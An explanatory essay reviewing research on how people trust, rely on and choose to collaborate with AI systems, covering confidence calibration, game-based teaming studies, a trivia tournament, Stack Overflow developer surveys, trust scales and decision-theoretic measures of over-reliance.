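Language models' answers often include no statement of confidence, so people have to guess it from the wording. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed 122 people answers and explanations from three older models, GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a small version of GPT-4o. Participants estimated how likely each answer was to be right and received no feedback. Their estimates separated right answers from wrong ones only slightly better than guessing, with an AUC of 0.59 to 0.60. The models' internal probabilities, which participants didn't see, had an AUC of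 0.75 to 0.78. People who considered themselves knowledgeable about a subject were not significantly better at judging the answers.

In another experiment by Steyvers and colleagues, 179 people saw explanations that varied in length and in how sure they sounded. People were less confident in an answer if its explanation began by expressing doubt. They were more confident if the explanation was longer, although the extra length didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones.

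Steyvers and colleagues also found that people generally overestimated the models' accuracy, but the researchers' choice of questions may have exaggerated the effect. They deliberately included many questions on which the models were unsure, and GPT-3.5 got only 55% of the multiple-choice questions right and PaLM 2 only 50%. Anyone who expected the models to do as well as they did on more typical questions would have overestimated their accuracy.

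Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues, in *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, suggest that people can sense an AI's miscalibration without feedback. They had 184 people answer each of 20 logic puzzles before and after seeing advice from a simulated AI, which was right on half of them. The researchers call eight of the puzzles calibrated, because the AI was either right with high confidence or wrong with low confidence, and seven miscalibrated, because it was either right with low confidence or wrong with high confidence. On the other five, it had medium confidence.

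The advice raised participants' accuracy by 20 percentage points on the calibrated puzzles but by only 2 points on the miscalibrated ones. Participants rated the advice slightly more useful on the calibrated puzzles, at 2.21 out of 4 compared with 2.09. The researchers think participants may have noticed inconsistencies without being able to say what they were.

But people could have produced the difference in accuracy just by following high-confidence advice and ignoring low-confidence advice. This works on the calibrated puzzles, where the high-confidence advice is right, and fails on the others. Fregosi and colleagues' measure of how readily people accepted wrong advice fits this explanation. It was 0.14 for both calibrated and low-confidence advice, and 0.46 for both miscalibrated and high-confidence advice. The figures match because wrong advice counted as calibrated only if the AI had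 low confidence in it.

The small difference in usefulness ratings may have come from the puzzles themselves, because everyone saw the same advice on the same puzzles. High-confidence advice was rated 2.48 and low-confidence advice 1.87, a difference about five times as large. People also had little chance of recognising wrong advice. Participants in a pilot study solved only about 26% of the puzzles on their own, compared with the 20% expected from guessing among the five options.

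In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of people answering questions with AI help, the AI's confidence did not strongly predict whether they switched to its answer. The effect of its confidence depended substantially on the quality of its explanation.

Pescetelli and Yeung's participants apparently noticed, without feedback, when their advisers had poor discrimination, meaning that the advisers' confidence didn't indicate when they were right. People who know enough about the task can notice this because an adviser with good discrimination agrees with them more often when she is sure. Agreement doesn't reveal overconfidence, because an AI that adds ten points to its confidence in every answer still agrees with the user on exactly the same questions.

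Even this ability may weaken if users' own confidence moves towards the AI's, as it did in Li and colleagues' experiment, because users then have less of an independent standard for judging the AI.

### Does trust follow calibration or visible errors?

People trust an AI less when researchers tell them it is miscalibrated, even if it is as accurate as a well-calibrated one. In a second version of the city experiment, researchers gave another 126 people feedback on the first ten photographs and told them whether the AI was underconfident, well calibrated or overconfident. Participants trusted the predictions of both miscalibrated AIs significantly less than those of the calibrated one.

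The most likely cause of this result is the description the researchers gave. "Overconfident" and "unconfident" sound like faults, and people may have trusted the AI less because of these words, without noticing any problem themselves. The number of errors can't explain the result, because all three AIs were 70% accurate. Average confidence can't explain it either, because people lost trust in both the most confident AI and the least confident one.

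Knowing about the overconfidence didn't significantly improve people's decisions. They accepted fewer of the overconfident AI's wrong answers than people in the first version had, but also fewer of its right ones. The calibrated AI raised people's accuracy by 12.5 percentage points, compared with 8.0 for the overconfident AI and 7.0 for the underconfident one.

The betting game gives better evidence that misleading confidence can reduce trust even when the AI makes no extra errors. People who saw five right answers with low confidence had a slightly more accurate AI than the control group, but they later bet less. They also earned 4.2 cents per question, compared with 5.2 in the control group and 4.0 among those who had seen confident errors. The low confidence had probably led them to reject right answers and lose money, so they had reason to doubt the AI afterwards.

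Trust therefore seems to fall when people see that an AI's confidence has misled them, rather than follow the AI's calibration, which is an average over many answers. People without feedback didn't notice a steady gap of ten points in the city experiment, while people with feedback in Li and Steyvers' experiment learned to correct for a gap of about 18 points.

Higher average confidence also does little to raise trust ratings by itself. In the first version of the city experiment, raising it from 60% to 80% increased trust by only 0.23 points out of 7, which could be due to chance. Higher confidence had a clearer effect on reliance, and Fregosi and colleagues found that it also made advice seem more useful. Usefulness is arguably closer to what a collaboration rating measures than to cognitive trust, so an AI's confidence may make people keener to work with it without making them trust it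 more.

People may also keep relying on a system after they have stopped trusting it. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), participants discussed claims with a helpful, mixed or unhelpful assistant and received feedback. Over four rounds, the unhelpful assistant's success rate at persuading people fell from 56% to 35%. But in a final round, when people were less sure of their own answers, the rate rose to 61%, significantly above chance. People rated this assistant's reliability at 2.5 out of 7, compared with 4.1 for the helpful one.

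The ratings also did not reflect a large difference in behaviour. People gave the mixed assistant a reliability rating of 3.9, almost the same as the helpful one, but by the fourth round it persuaded them only 54% of the time, compared with 95% for the helpful one. *The Belief Update Gate* (2026) similarly warns that feedback can change what people report about an AI without changing how much they rely on it.

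These findings help us interpret the low trust in Davinci in Kural and colleagues' study. Its users might have trusted it at least as much as other people trusted RoBERTa or LSTM if they hadn't seen the review page before rating it.

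## Other reasons to work with a system one distrusts

Someone who has watched a system make many mistakes may still want to work with it. Shared confidence might be part of the attraction. A more practical reason is that the user can benefit from the system without trusting any answer in advance, if its right answers are valuable and its errors are easy to catch.

### How checking makes an inaccurate system useful

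Take a system that is right on 42% of tasks, the accuracy Davinci had in Kural and colleagues' study. Assume, purely for illustration, that each right answer is worth 10 to the user, that checking an answer costs 2 and always reveals an error, and that an error the user doesn't catch costs 15. If p is the system's accuracy, G the gain from a right answer, C the cost of a check and L the loss from an uncaught error, the average value per task is

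$$V_{\text{checked}}=pG-C,\qquad V_{\text{unchecked}}=pG-(1-p)L$$

A user who checks every answer gains 0.42 × 10 − 2 = 2.2 per task. A user who checks nothing loses 4.5, because the right answers add 4.2 but the errors subtract 0.58 × 15 = 8.7. The table gives the results for other levels of accuracy.

| System's accuracy | Value with checking | Value without checking | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
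| 10% | −1.0 | −12.5 | Don't use it |
| 42% | 2.2 | −4.5 | Use it and check |
| 60% | 4.0 | 0.0 | Use it and check |
| 80% | 6.0 | 5.0 | Use it and check |
| 90% | 7.0 | 7.5 | Use it without checking |

With these costs, using the system and checking everything is the best choice at any accuracy between 20% and about 87%. If one person thought the system was right 42% of the time and another thought 80%, their cognitive trust would differ greatly, but both would have good reason to say they would work with it and should check every answer.

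The formula for checked use doesn't include the loss from an uncaught error, so higher stakes are no reason to give up a system if the user checks everything. If that loss were 150 instead of 15, checked use would still yield 2.2 per task, but the user would need to keep checking until the system's accuracy passed 98.7%.

The argument fails when checking takes too much effort. In the example, the effort of a check outweighs the value of the right answers once it exceeds 4.2. Some answers are much easier to check than to find. Multiplying 83 by 97 by hand takes a minute, while finding these factors of 8,051 takes a good deal longer. But to check whether one sentence follows from another, a person has to read both and decide, which is the whole task. Checking therefore hardly explains why Davinci's six users rated it highly as a collaborator.

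AI-generated code is only partly easy to check, since a developer can run it but may miss a subtle fault. Code that is nearly right can take longer to check than code that is obviously wrong. In its annual survey of programmers, the question-and-answer site Stack Overflow (2025) asked what frustrated them about AI tools. The most common complaint, from 66%, was that solutions were "almost right, but not quite", and 45% said that debugging AI-generated code took more time.

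The argument also fails when people skip checks or do them badly. In the example with 42% accuracy, a user who leaves one answer in three unchecked ends up slightly worse off. So does a user who checks every answer but misses just over a quarter of the errors.

People are probably most tempted to skip checks when a system is nearly always right. Suppose it is right 99% of the time and an uncaught error costs $1,000. Each unchecked answer then costs $10 on average, so a $2 check is well worth doing. But 99 checks in 100 will find nothing, and a user could easily give up checking after a few weeks. Even Schwartz, who knew that Claude needed checking, missed a wrong formula for a time.

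A system with good discrimination can reduce the need for checks. Suppose the system gives high confidence to 40 of 100 answers, 36 of which are right, and low confidence to the other 60, of which only six are right. Its accuracy is still 42%. The user could discard the low-confidence answers and check the rest, which would yield 2.8 per task instead of 2.2. Accepting the high-confidence answers without checking them would yield 3.0, because 90% of them are right. This user could sensibly rate the system's accuracy as poor and still accept its high-confidence answers without checking them.

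### When people pass over a competent partner

People choose partners for how they behave as well as for what they gain from the answers, so they may reject one they consider competent. In *Human-AI Collaboration*, Mayer, Song and colleagues (2025) had 287 people play a simple computer game with AI agents. The person and the agent each steered a marker around a circular area to catch moving targets worth up to 15 points. A target vanished once either of them caught it, and the aim was to maximize the team's score. One version was sparse, with at most five targets at a time, and the other was dense, with up to 15.

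The researchers built five agents from the same planning program. Each participant played both versions with two of the agents, rated each agent and said which one they preferred. The last two columns of the table show how often people chose each agent over the other one they had played with. An agent with average appeal would score 50%.

| Agent | How it behaved | Chosen in the sparse game | Chosen in the dense game |
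|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorant | Took no account of what the person was doing | 20% | 23% |
| Omit | Left alone any target the person was about to catch | 65% | 62% |
| Divide | Like Omit, but also kept to the half of the area away from the person | 49% | 68% |
| Delay | Like Omit, but paused before going after a new target | 50% | 54% |
| Bottom-Feeder | Like Omit, but went for low-value targets first | 67% | 44% |

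The Ignorant agent was by far the least popular, although it caught the most points and its teams had the best average score in the sparse game, with Omit's teams close behind. In the dense game, Omit's teams had a slight lead that could be due to chance. But the Ignorant agent often took targets that its partner was already chasing, and people's own scores were lowest when they played with it. One participant explained that a different agent "felt less like competition and more like a fellow teammate".

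In the sparse game, participants also rated the Ignorant agent as competent as Divide and Delay. Yet 76% of those who played with both Ignorant and Divide preferred Divide, and 79% of those who played with both Ignorant and Delay preferred Delay. Most of them turned down a partner whose competence they recognised, which is the reverse of valuing a collaborator while distrusting its judgement.

The dense game came closer to the original case. Participants rated Bottom-Feeder less competent than any other agent, including the Ignorant one, since chasing low-value targets makes little sense when better ones are everywhere. Even so, 71% of those who played with both preferred Bottom-Feeder to the Ignorant agent. With 287 people split across ten pairs of agents, only about 29 compared these two, so the true share could be anywhere from about 53% to 84%.

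Mayer and colleagues then tested how well they could predict which of two agents a person would choose. Their objective measures were the person's score, the agent's score, the gap between them, the number of targets the agent had "stolen" and how often the two players' paths crossed. A statistical model using these measures predicted 62% of choices correctly in both the sparse and dense versions of the game, against 50% for guessing. A model using people's ratings of the agents predicted 84% correctly in the sparse version and 81% in the dense one.

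The gap between the two players' scores affected people's choices, but neither score had a noticeable effect by itself. People preferred agents whose scores were close to their own, and they minded falling behind the agent more than getting ahead of it. Two ratings helped predict choices in both versions: whether the agent seemed to understand the person's intentions, and whether it had a similar playing style. The result for playing style recalls the idea that people favour partners like themselves. Ratings of competence did not help predict choices in either version.

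The 84% partly measures how consistent people's answers were, because they gave the ratings around the time they made their choice, and someone who has decided they like an agent will probably also say that it was fun to play with. Perceived competence may also have influenced the choice indirectly. If competent agents seemed easier to play with, the effect of competence would appear in the model as an effect of ease.

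The game was also a limited test of cognitive trust, because nobody had to depend on the agent's judgement. Partners could see how many targets an agent caught, so they did not have to take its skill on faith. If people had been choosing an agent to play alone for money, they might well have picked the one they liked least.

Siu, Peña and colleagues (2021) had found a similar split between performance and preference a few years earlier. In *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi*, they asked 29 people to play the card game Hanabi with two AI partners. Players see each other's cards but not their own, and must build piles of cards in the right order using a limited number of hints. They therefore have to work out what a partner means by each hint.

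One partner was SmartBot, which followed rules written by a programmer. The other was Other-Play, a neural network trained by trial and error to cooperate with unfamiliar partners. Participants played three games with each and did not know which was which. Their scores with the two partners did not differ significantly, but they preferred SmartBot on nearly every question, including which agent they trusted more.

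In this study, trust and preference went together, but performance did not match them. People's ratings of how well an agent had played had no significant correlation with the score. With only 29 participants, the study could have missed a modest difference in scores. Still, it doesn't support the idea that people enjoy working with one agent and trust another.

*In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2025) returned to the question with 241 people and a wider range of agents, including one that made random moves. Again, the score that a person and an agent achieved together only weakly predicted the person's preference. Some measures of the agent's style of play predicted it better, including how varied its moves were and how often it made moves that were plainly good or bad whatever its partner did. Playing a card that the hints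 have already shown to be unplayable, for example, is plainly bad.

The researchers conclude that designers should train agents both to score highly and to avoid moves that a human partner would see as irrational. This makes it harder to separate willingness to work with an agent from trust in it. Kural and colleagues measured trust with a question about "rational decisions", and in Hanabi people seem to want an agent as a partner partly because it appears to make such decisions.

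### How attentive behaviour raises trust as well

Manor and colleagues found that considerate behaviour can raise both collaboration ratings and cognitive trust, even when the partner performs badly. This is some evidence against the idea that being considerate makes a partner better company but no more believable.

Eighty students each searched an outdoor area with a robotic dog. The student and the robot took turns looking for cubes printed with symbols, which the student needed to decode a two-word message. A hidden researcher controlled the robot, and its competence and attentiveness varied between groups. The competent robot found useful cubes, while the incompetent one found only one useful cube and otherwise found nothing or irrelevant cubes. The attentive robot followed the student around, hopped about when they found a useful cube and lowered its head when they didn't. The inattentive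 robot kept its distance and showed no reaction.

Afterwards, each student solved nine visual puzzles. The robot first walked to the answer it recommended for each puzzle, and it was wrong on five. The researchers told all the students that the robot was still learning and might make mistakes, and gave no feedback on the answers. They then measured cognitive trust with a version of McAllister's questionnaire and interviewed the students. The table shows the share of students in each group who described high trust in the robot's abilities, and the share who described a strong sense of collaboration. Each share includes only the students who talked about that subject.

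| Robot | High cognitive trust | Strong sense of collaboration |
|---|---|---|
| Competent and attentive | 72% | 90% |
| Competent and inattentive | 68% | 50% |
| Incompetent and attentive | 68% | 75% |
| Incompetent and inattentive | 30% | 15% |

When the robot was incompetent, attentive behaviour raised both shares sharply. In the questionnaire, students likewise reported trusting the incompetent but attentive robot about as much as the competent ones. They also followed its wrong recommendations about as often. They followed the incompetent and inattentive robot less, though this difference was of borderline statistical significance.

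The students evidently noticed the errors, because they rated the incompetent robots as less competent on a separate scale (5.5 out of 9, compared with 7.0). Some trusted the attentive one anyway. One student said he trusted it "not because it's always right" but because it made him feel he could count on it. Others sympathised with its mistakes because they made mistakes themselves.

Some students had a less emotional reason. One argued that the robot had "sensed" her, which showed how sophisticated it was. A robot that finds nothing and ignores its partner may look broken, whereas following someone and reacting to what they find takes some ability. Students may therefore have taken the robot's attentiveness partly as evidence of competence, though it was weak evidence because following a person has little to do with solving visual puzzles.

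This is evidence against a clean separation between trust and a sense of collaboration, because a single change in the robot's behaviour affected both. But the two were still partly separate. With a competent robot, attentive behaviour raised the share of students who felt a strong sense of collaboration from 50% to 90%, while the share who described high trust rose only from 68% to 72%. Trust was equally common for the competent but inattentive robot and the incompetent but attentive one, yet more students felt they had collaborated with the attentive one.

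Each group had only about 20 students, so the difference between 50% and 75% could easily be due to chance. Feeling that one worked together with a robot is also not quite the same as being willing to do so again. One student who worked with a competent but inattentive robot said, "I was in charge", which some people would consider ideal.

The practical case for using a distrusted system depends on checking its work. Attentive behaviour can undermine that case by creating trust, because people who feel they can count on the system have less reason to check. Someone who works with a charming but inaccurate system may start out intending to verify everything and gradually stop.

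### Accepting a system's answers without letting it act alone

People can avoid part of this risk by deciding in advance what a system may do without them. *AI, Take the Wheel* distinguishes delegation, which means letting an AI act without first seeing its answer, from adoption, which means reading the answer and then deciding whether to use it. A single question about trust would combine these two decisions.

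The researchers organised two trivia tournaments for 23 experienced players in nine teams. Each team also had two AI agents, built on models that are now old, such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In the first part of each round, a moderator read out a question whose clues gradually became easier, and any player, human or AI, could buzz in. A right answer earned 10 points, while a wrong one could lose the team 5 points and barred the whole team from trying again.

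The team that answered correctly then got a three-part bonus question worth 10 points per part. For each part, the human players first agreed on their own answer. They then saw their two AI teammates' answers, with explanations and confidence scores, and chose the team's final answer.

Teams could mute an AI teammate, which stopped it from buzzing in for the rest of the game, but its suggestions still appeared on bonus questions. A team could therefore stop an AI from acting alone and still use its knowledge. In one game, the moderator had read only as far as a large-headed man with a multi-coloured top hat when an AI buzzed in and answered "Willy Wonka" with 90% confidence. The correct answer was Christ, and the team immediately asked to mute the AI, though it would still have seen the AI's suggestions on later bonus questions.

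The tournaments produced 387 decisions about delegation and 1,440 about adoption. About 29% of the AIs' buzzes were wrong, compared with 20% of the humans'. Even if every wrong buzz lost 5 points, an AI buzz would earn 0.71 × 10 − 0.29 × 5 = 5.6 points on average. But a wrong buzz also took away the human players' chance to answer and to win a bonus question worth up to 30 points. The researchers estimate that eight of the nine teams scored more by muting AIs than they would have by leaving them all active.

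On the bonus questions, an AI's mistake did harm only if the humans accepted it. On about half of the parts, the human players had no answer or weren't confident in one. In those cases, they adopted an AI's answer 96% of the time, and the AI was right 73% of the time. Across all the parts, the human players' first answers were right 43% of the time, a randomly chosen AI teammate's 59%, and the teams' final answers 82%.

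The example with checking would lead one to expect this pattern. Players restricted the AIs where a mistake was costly and nobody could stop it, and used them freely where they could look at the answer first. The results don't show that players distrusted the AIs' knowledge, though. An AI may know a lot and still buzz in too early, so a team that muted it may have doubted only its timing. A more direct test would be to count how often teams adopted answers from AIs they had muted. The researchers have released the game data, so others could try this.

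Wrong answers were occasionally useful too. When neither the humans nor their AI teammates had started with the right answer, the team still found it 5.5% of the time. Such cases made up only about 1% of all the bonus parts. The simple formulas for checking leave out this benefit because they assign no value to wrong answers. Schwartz might also find a draft useful even when he has to correct it.

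The tournaments also complicate the findings from the target game and Hanabi, where performance barely predicted which partners people preferred. Before each round, teams took turns picking their AI teammates, which they knew only by nickname and by the behaviour they had seen. Teams tended to pick the AIs that went on to earn more points. The correlation was 0.76 in the in-person tournament and 0.57 in the online one. The online result was not statistically significant, because each tournament had only eight AIs.

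One likely reason for the difference is that the trivia players wanted to win. They were competing for prizes and the respect of other enthusiasts, while participants in the target game got the same payment whatever their score. The trivia players could also see when an AI had made a mistake and how much it had hurt the team. People may choose a pleasant partner over an accurate one unless a lot depends on the result. That would fit Jaquiery and Yeung's finding that people strongly preferred an accurate adviser to an agreeable one once they received feedback.

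### What surveys of software developers can show

Outside the laboratory, software developers are the obvious group to check for people who use AI without trusting it, because most of them use it and many can test its output. In Stack Overflow's 2025 survey, about 79% of respondents used AI tools in their work at least occasionally, and 47% used them daily. But 46% distrusted the accuracy of the output, while only 33% trusted it.

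Such totals don't show how many people both use AI tools and distrust them, since the people who distrust AI might be the ones who avoid it, but they do set a minimum. Even if all the non-users had distrusted AI, they would account for only about 21 of the 46 percentage points. At least 24% of respondents must therefore have used AI tools while distrusting their accuracy, assuming that nearly the same people answered both questions. By the same reasoning, at least 10% distrusted the tools and used them at least weekly.

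*Domain expertise still wanted* (2026), a Stack Overflow article on a later survey, reports that 49% of daily users in the 2025 survey trusted AI, compared with 30% of weekly users. About half of the daily users didn't say they trusted it, though some of them neither trusted nor distrusted it. The comparison also shows that trust and use tend to go together. The totals alone don't reveal this link, because total use can far exceed total trust even when people who use AI more also trust it more.

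The most recent survey, from Stack Overflow (2026), drew 30,903 responses. Stack Overflow asked 14,304 people how much they trusted the output of AI tools or agents, but it no longer asked about accuracy and it offered different answers:

| Answer | Share |
|---|---|
| I trust it when I can easily verify the output | 48.0% |
| I trust it for many tasks, but not important work decisions | 16.3% |
| I trust it for low-risk work tasks only | 16.3% |
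| I do not trust it for most work tasks | 12.3% |
| I trust it for many tasks, including important work decisions | 6.6% |
| Not sure, or I don't use AI tools | 0.5% |

Stack Overflow concludes that more than 87% of developers now have some trust in AI output, "a huge increase from 31% last year". Trust may well have grown, since the tools are much better, but these figures can't show it because the survey's answer options changed. Four of the new options begin with "I trust it", and a developer who "somewhat distrusted" AI's accuracy in 2025 could choose the first of them in 2026 without having changed their mind.

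Almost half of the developers chose that first answer, which describes the situation in the example with checking. By Mayer, Davis and Schoorman's definition, this is hardly trust, because a person who accepts only what they can verify takes very little risk. Only the 23% who trust AI for "many tasks" clearly meet that definition, and most of them make an exception for important decisions.

In the same survey, 62% of respondents had a favourable view of using AI tools in their work, which is probably the closest the survey comes to a rating of AI as a collaborator. However, 77% either didn't trust the output for most tasks or trusted it only for low-risk tasks or when they could easily verify it. At least 39% must therefore have been in both groups.

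The totals don't show whether anyone had a favourable view of AI but no trust in it for most tasks. The 12% who reported no trust for most tasks could all be among the 21% who had an unfavourable view. Stack Overflow publishes each person's answers, according to Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026), so anyone can count the developers who reported both a favourable view and no trust for most tasks.

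Developers also seem to rely on AI where they can check its work. According to Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026), 67% of those who develop with AI use it to write code in areas they know well and 61% use it for debugging. Only 20% use it to deploy, run or troubleshoot the live systems that customers depend on. Mistakes in familiar code are easier to spot, and a mistake in a live system can do damage before anyone sees it.

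Developers also seem to check AI against other sources when they are learning. In partnership with OpenAI, Stack Overflow surveyed almost 900 of its users in February 2026, and 58% said they used AI at work every day. Only 1% learned with AI alone, while 58% combined it with technical documentation. Lack of trust in the results was the main obstacle to learning with AI, even among daily users, 38% of whom mentioned it.

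How much people use AI is a poor measure of how they rate it as a collaborator. Some developers may use it because a manager expects it or because they fear for their jobs. Stack Overflow remarks that everybody is "being asked to get onboard or get left behind". A reluctant user who distrusts AI has consistent attitudes, even if their behaviour suggests otherwise. The question about favourable views partly avoids this problem. In 2026, 71% of daily users had a favourable view, so most of them don't seem to be using AI against their will.

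People may use AI more because they trust it, or they may come to trust it because they have used it often and learned what it does well. Use and trust may also both depend on the kind of work, since a developer whose tasks suit AI will see it succeed more often. Researchers can't distinguish these explanations by surveying each person only once.

The respondents also do not represent all developers. They choose to take part, and Stack Overflow recruits them mainly through its own website, blog and mailing list, as Our World in Data points out. People who still visit a site where humans answer programming questions may trust AI less than those who have stopped. This could shift every percentage in the survey, including the minimum overlaps.

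Finally, the questions are about AI tools in general, and many developers use more than one. Among those who use coding agents, 66% use Claude Code and 59% use GitHub Copilot, so at least a quarter use both. Someone who enjoys working with one and distrusts the other could report a favourable view and low trust without feeling both ways about either tool.

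## How to evaluate human-AI teams when the ratings diverge

If people like working with a system but distrust its judgement, an evaluator still has to find out whether they perform better with it than without it. Neither rating measures this, so the evaluator also needs to record what people do with the system's answers and how often the team is right.

| Measure | What it shows | What it leaves open |
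|---|---|---|
| Collaboration rating | Whether people would choose to work with the system | Whether they would depend on its answers |
| Cognitive trust scale | How competent and reliable people believe it is | Whether they are right, and whether they act on the belief |
| Reliance on right and wrong advice | Which answers people accept and reject | Why they do so |
| Team accuracy | Whether the team beats the person or the system alone | What caused a poor result |

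Trust ratings and reliance can change by different amounts after an AI makes an error. *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk* (Fike, Wang and Bashir, 2026) reviewed six studies, only one of which deliberately exposed people to an AI's errors. In that study, people's trust ratings fell further than their reliance. An evaluator who had collected only the ratings would have overestimated how much people had reduced their reliance on the AI.

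Ratings of teamwork need a similar check. *Who is Helping Whom?* (2025) asked players after each round of a game whether their AI partner had tried to work with them. It also measured how much the partners' actions depended on each other, and found that the teams had not used cooperative strategies.

### Scales for cognitive and affective trust

Researchers can estimate the reliability of a scale with several items, unlike that of the single question Kural and colleagues asked. The usual estimate is Cronbach's alpha, which is close to 1 when people answer the items consistently.

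*Trusting Your AI Agent Emotionally and Cognitively* (Shang, Hsieh and Shah, 2024) presents a scale made of 27 pairs of opposite adjectives. Eighteen pairs, including "unreliable/reliable", "incompetent/competent" and "irrational/rational", measure cognitive trust. The other nine, such as "apathetic/empathetic", measure affective trust. People mark a point between the two adjectives, so a habit of agreeing with every statement can't inflate their scores.

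Two other scales use statements. The scale in *Revisiting Trust in the Era of Generative AI* includes "The AI is reliable" for competence and "AI is my close friend" for affective trust. De Duro, Veltri and colleagues (2025) adapted McAllister's two kinds of trust into a six-statement scale in *Measuring and identifying factors of individuals' trust in Large Language Models*.

| Scale | Cognitive items (alpha) | Affective items (alpha) | Correlation between the two |
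|---|---|---|---|
| Shang and colleagues | 18 (0.98) | 9 (0.96) | 0.78 |
| *Revisiting Trust in the Era of Generative AI* | 6 (0.86) | 6 (0.94) | 0.59 |
| De Duro and colleagues | 3 (0.78) | 3 (0.89) | 0.94 |

The correlation of 0.94 means De Duro and colleagues' two subscales barely differ. *The persuasive power of large language models* (2026) found a correlation of 0.97 between benevolence and integrity in another trust scale and treated them as one. But the figures in the table come from different methods. Shang and colleagues' 0.78 is from an exploratory analysis, which looks for groups of items without fixing them in advance. De Duro and colleagues' exploratory figure was 0.77, and it rose to 0.94 only when they dropped two items and tested a fixed grouping on new data. Shang and colleagues' subscales may therefore be less distinct than they look.

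Experiments give better evidence than correlations, because they show whether one kind of trust can change without the other. Shang and colleagues showed 168 people conversations with an AI assistant, and varied its warmth and its competence separately. Each subscale responded to the change it was meant to detect. But when they varied only warmth, in a smaller test with 44 people, the warmer assistant scored higher on both affective trust (by 0.95 points on a seven-point scale) and cognitive trust (by 0.80 points). A scale can distinguish the two kinds of trust even if a designer can't easily change one alone.

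The wording of some items is a more basic problem. De Duro and colleagues' cognitive subscale includes "Despite trusting LLMs' results overall, the last word is always mine". Agreeing with this counts as trust, though someone who insists on the last word may trust the model very little. *Public trust in generative artificial intelligence in China* (2026) describes a scale with statements such as "I would trust generative AI tools more if they could explain their outputs". People could agree with that whether they trust these tools a great deal or not at all.

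Shang and colleagues' adjectives are the best of these choices for an evaluator who needs to measure only cognitive trust. Eighteen pairs are probably more than necessary, since six would still have an alpha of about 0.94 if all the pairs are about equally good.

### What a collaboration scale would need

No scale in these studies measures willingness to work with a system as carefully. *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (Attig, Wiebel-Herboth and colleagues, 2026) comes closest, with two scales tested on 409 people who played Hanabi, checked facts with a chatbot or used a car's trip planner. One scale has 14 statements about the partner's behaviour, such as "the agent was able to react to external guidance". The other has nine statements about the team, such as "The agent and I were a team".

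The 14-statement scale is very consistent, with an average alpha of 0.93, but it overlaps with trust. On average, its scores correlated at 0.74 with ratings of competence and 0.66 with ratings of trustworthiness. Part of this overlap comes from the scale itself, which includes the statement "the agent was dependable". People also answered all the questions in one sitting, which Attig and colleagues acknowledge may have inflated the correlations.

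Neither scale includes a statement about whether people would work with the partner again. A scale for collaboration ratings would need several, such as "I would choose this system for my next set of questions" and "I would rather do this task alone", with agreement on the second counting against the system. The instructions should make clear whether the person can check the system's answers before using them. The statements should leave out reliability, competence and the person's own contribution. In Attig and colleagues' Hanabi study, people rated their own contribution at 4.5 to 4.7 out of 6 whether their partner was a human, a good program or a poor one.

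Researchers would then have to show that the new scale measures something other than trust. Two groups of items should fit people's answers better than one. The scale should also predict which system people choose when they have money at stake, because a questionnaire alone would not be conclusive. *Revisiting Trust in the Era of Generative AI* found a correlation of 0.37 between trust and collaborative behaviour, close to the 0.3 in Kural and colleagues' study, but both trust and behaviour were self-reported.

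### Counting over-reliance and under-reliance

Researchers usually define over-reliance as accepting wrong advice and under-reliance as rejecting right advice. Suppose a person answers 100 two-choice questions, then sees an AI's answers and makes a final choice on each. Alone, the person gets 64 right and the AI gets 76. They agree on 60 questions and get 50 of those right. On the other 40, one of them must be right, and only these questions show whether the person relies on the AI.

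| | Person takes the AI's answer | Person keeps their own answer |
|---|---|---|
| AI is right (26 questions) | 20 | 6 (under-reliance) |
| AI is wrong (14 questions) | 10 (over-reliance) | 4 |

The person accepted 71% of the wrong advice and rejected 23% of the right advice, so it seems they should follow the AI less. But the team got 50 + 20 + 4 = 74 questions right, and the person would have got 76 by always following the AI, so it also seems they should follow it more.

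Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, point out that the usual definition leads to such contradictions. It judges each decision by how it turned out, although a sensible decision can turn out badly. They define the reliance level as the share of disagreements in which the person takes the AI's answer:

$$\gamma=\Pr(\text{final answer}=\text{AI's answer}\mid\text{AI's answer}\neq\text{person's answer})$$

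The rate here is 30/40, or 75%. Guo and colleagues judge whether such a rate is too high by comparing the person with a rational decision-maker who has the same information and knows how often each party is right in similar cases.

Suppose the AI was confident in 20 of the 40 disagreements and right in 18 of them. It was unsure in the other 20 and right in 8. The person's best policy is to follow the AI when it is confident and otherwise keep their own answer, which gives 18 + 12 = 30 right answers. The appropriate reliance level is therefore 50%, and the person over-relies.

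| Decision-maker | Right answers |
|---|---|
| The person (B) | 74 |
| Someone who always follows the better party, here the AI (R₀) | 76 |
| A rational decision-maker who must follow the AI in 30 disagreements (Rₘ) | 78 |
| A rational decision-maker with a free choice (R) | 80 |
| Someone who knows every answer in advance and picks the right one | 90 |

The person made 16 mistakes in the 40 disagreements. Ten of these were down to the limits of the available information, since even the rational decision-maker would have made that many. Two came from following the AI too often, and four from following it on the wrong questions. Guo and colleagues express the avoidable losses as shares of what a rational decision-maker gains from having both answers:

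$$\text{reliance loss}=\frac{R-R_m}{R-R_0}=0.5,\qquad \text{discrimination loss}=\frac{R_m-B}{R-R_0}=1.0$$

"Discrimination" here means the person's ability to tell when the AI is the better choice, not the AI's confidence. In this example, relying on the AI less often would recover at most a third of the avoidable loss unless the person also got better at choosing when to follow it.

Guo and colleagues used this method to reanalyse an experiment by Bansal and colleagues that used questions from a law school admission test. Bansal's team suspected that explanations had made people rely on the AI too much. Guo's team found that people did follow the AI too often, but that this lowered their performance only slightly. Most of the loss in performance came from following the AI on the wrong questions.

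The main analysis may overstate the discrimination loss because it calculated the best choices from the same data it used to score people. When every question has a different text, this nearly gives the rational decision-maker the correct answers. Guo and colleagues report reaching the same conclusions with a more cautious estimate that groups similar cases.

The method also requires a record of each person's answer before they see the AI's. It allows only a choice between the two, so it gives no credit to teams that find a third answer, as the trivia teams sometimes did.

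### Why a partner who agrees may add nothing

If a person and a system are each right 70% of the time and make the same mistakes, the team can't exceed 70% by choosing between their answers. If their mistakes are independent, both are wrong on 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% of questions, so at least one is right on 91%. The table gives the possibilities for questions with two answers.

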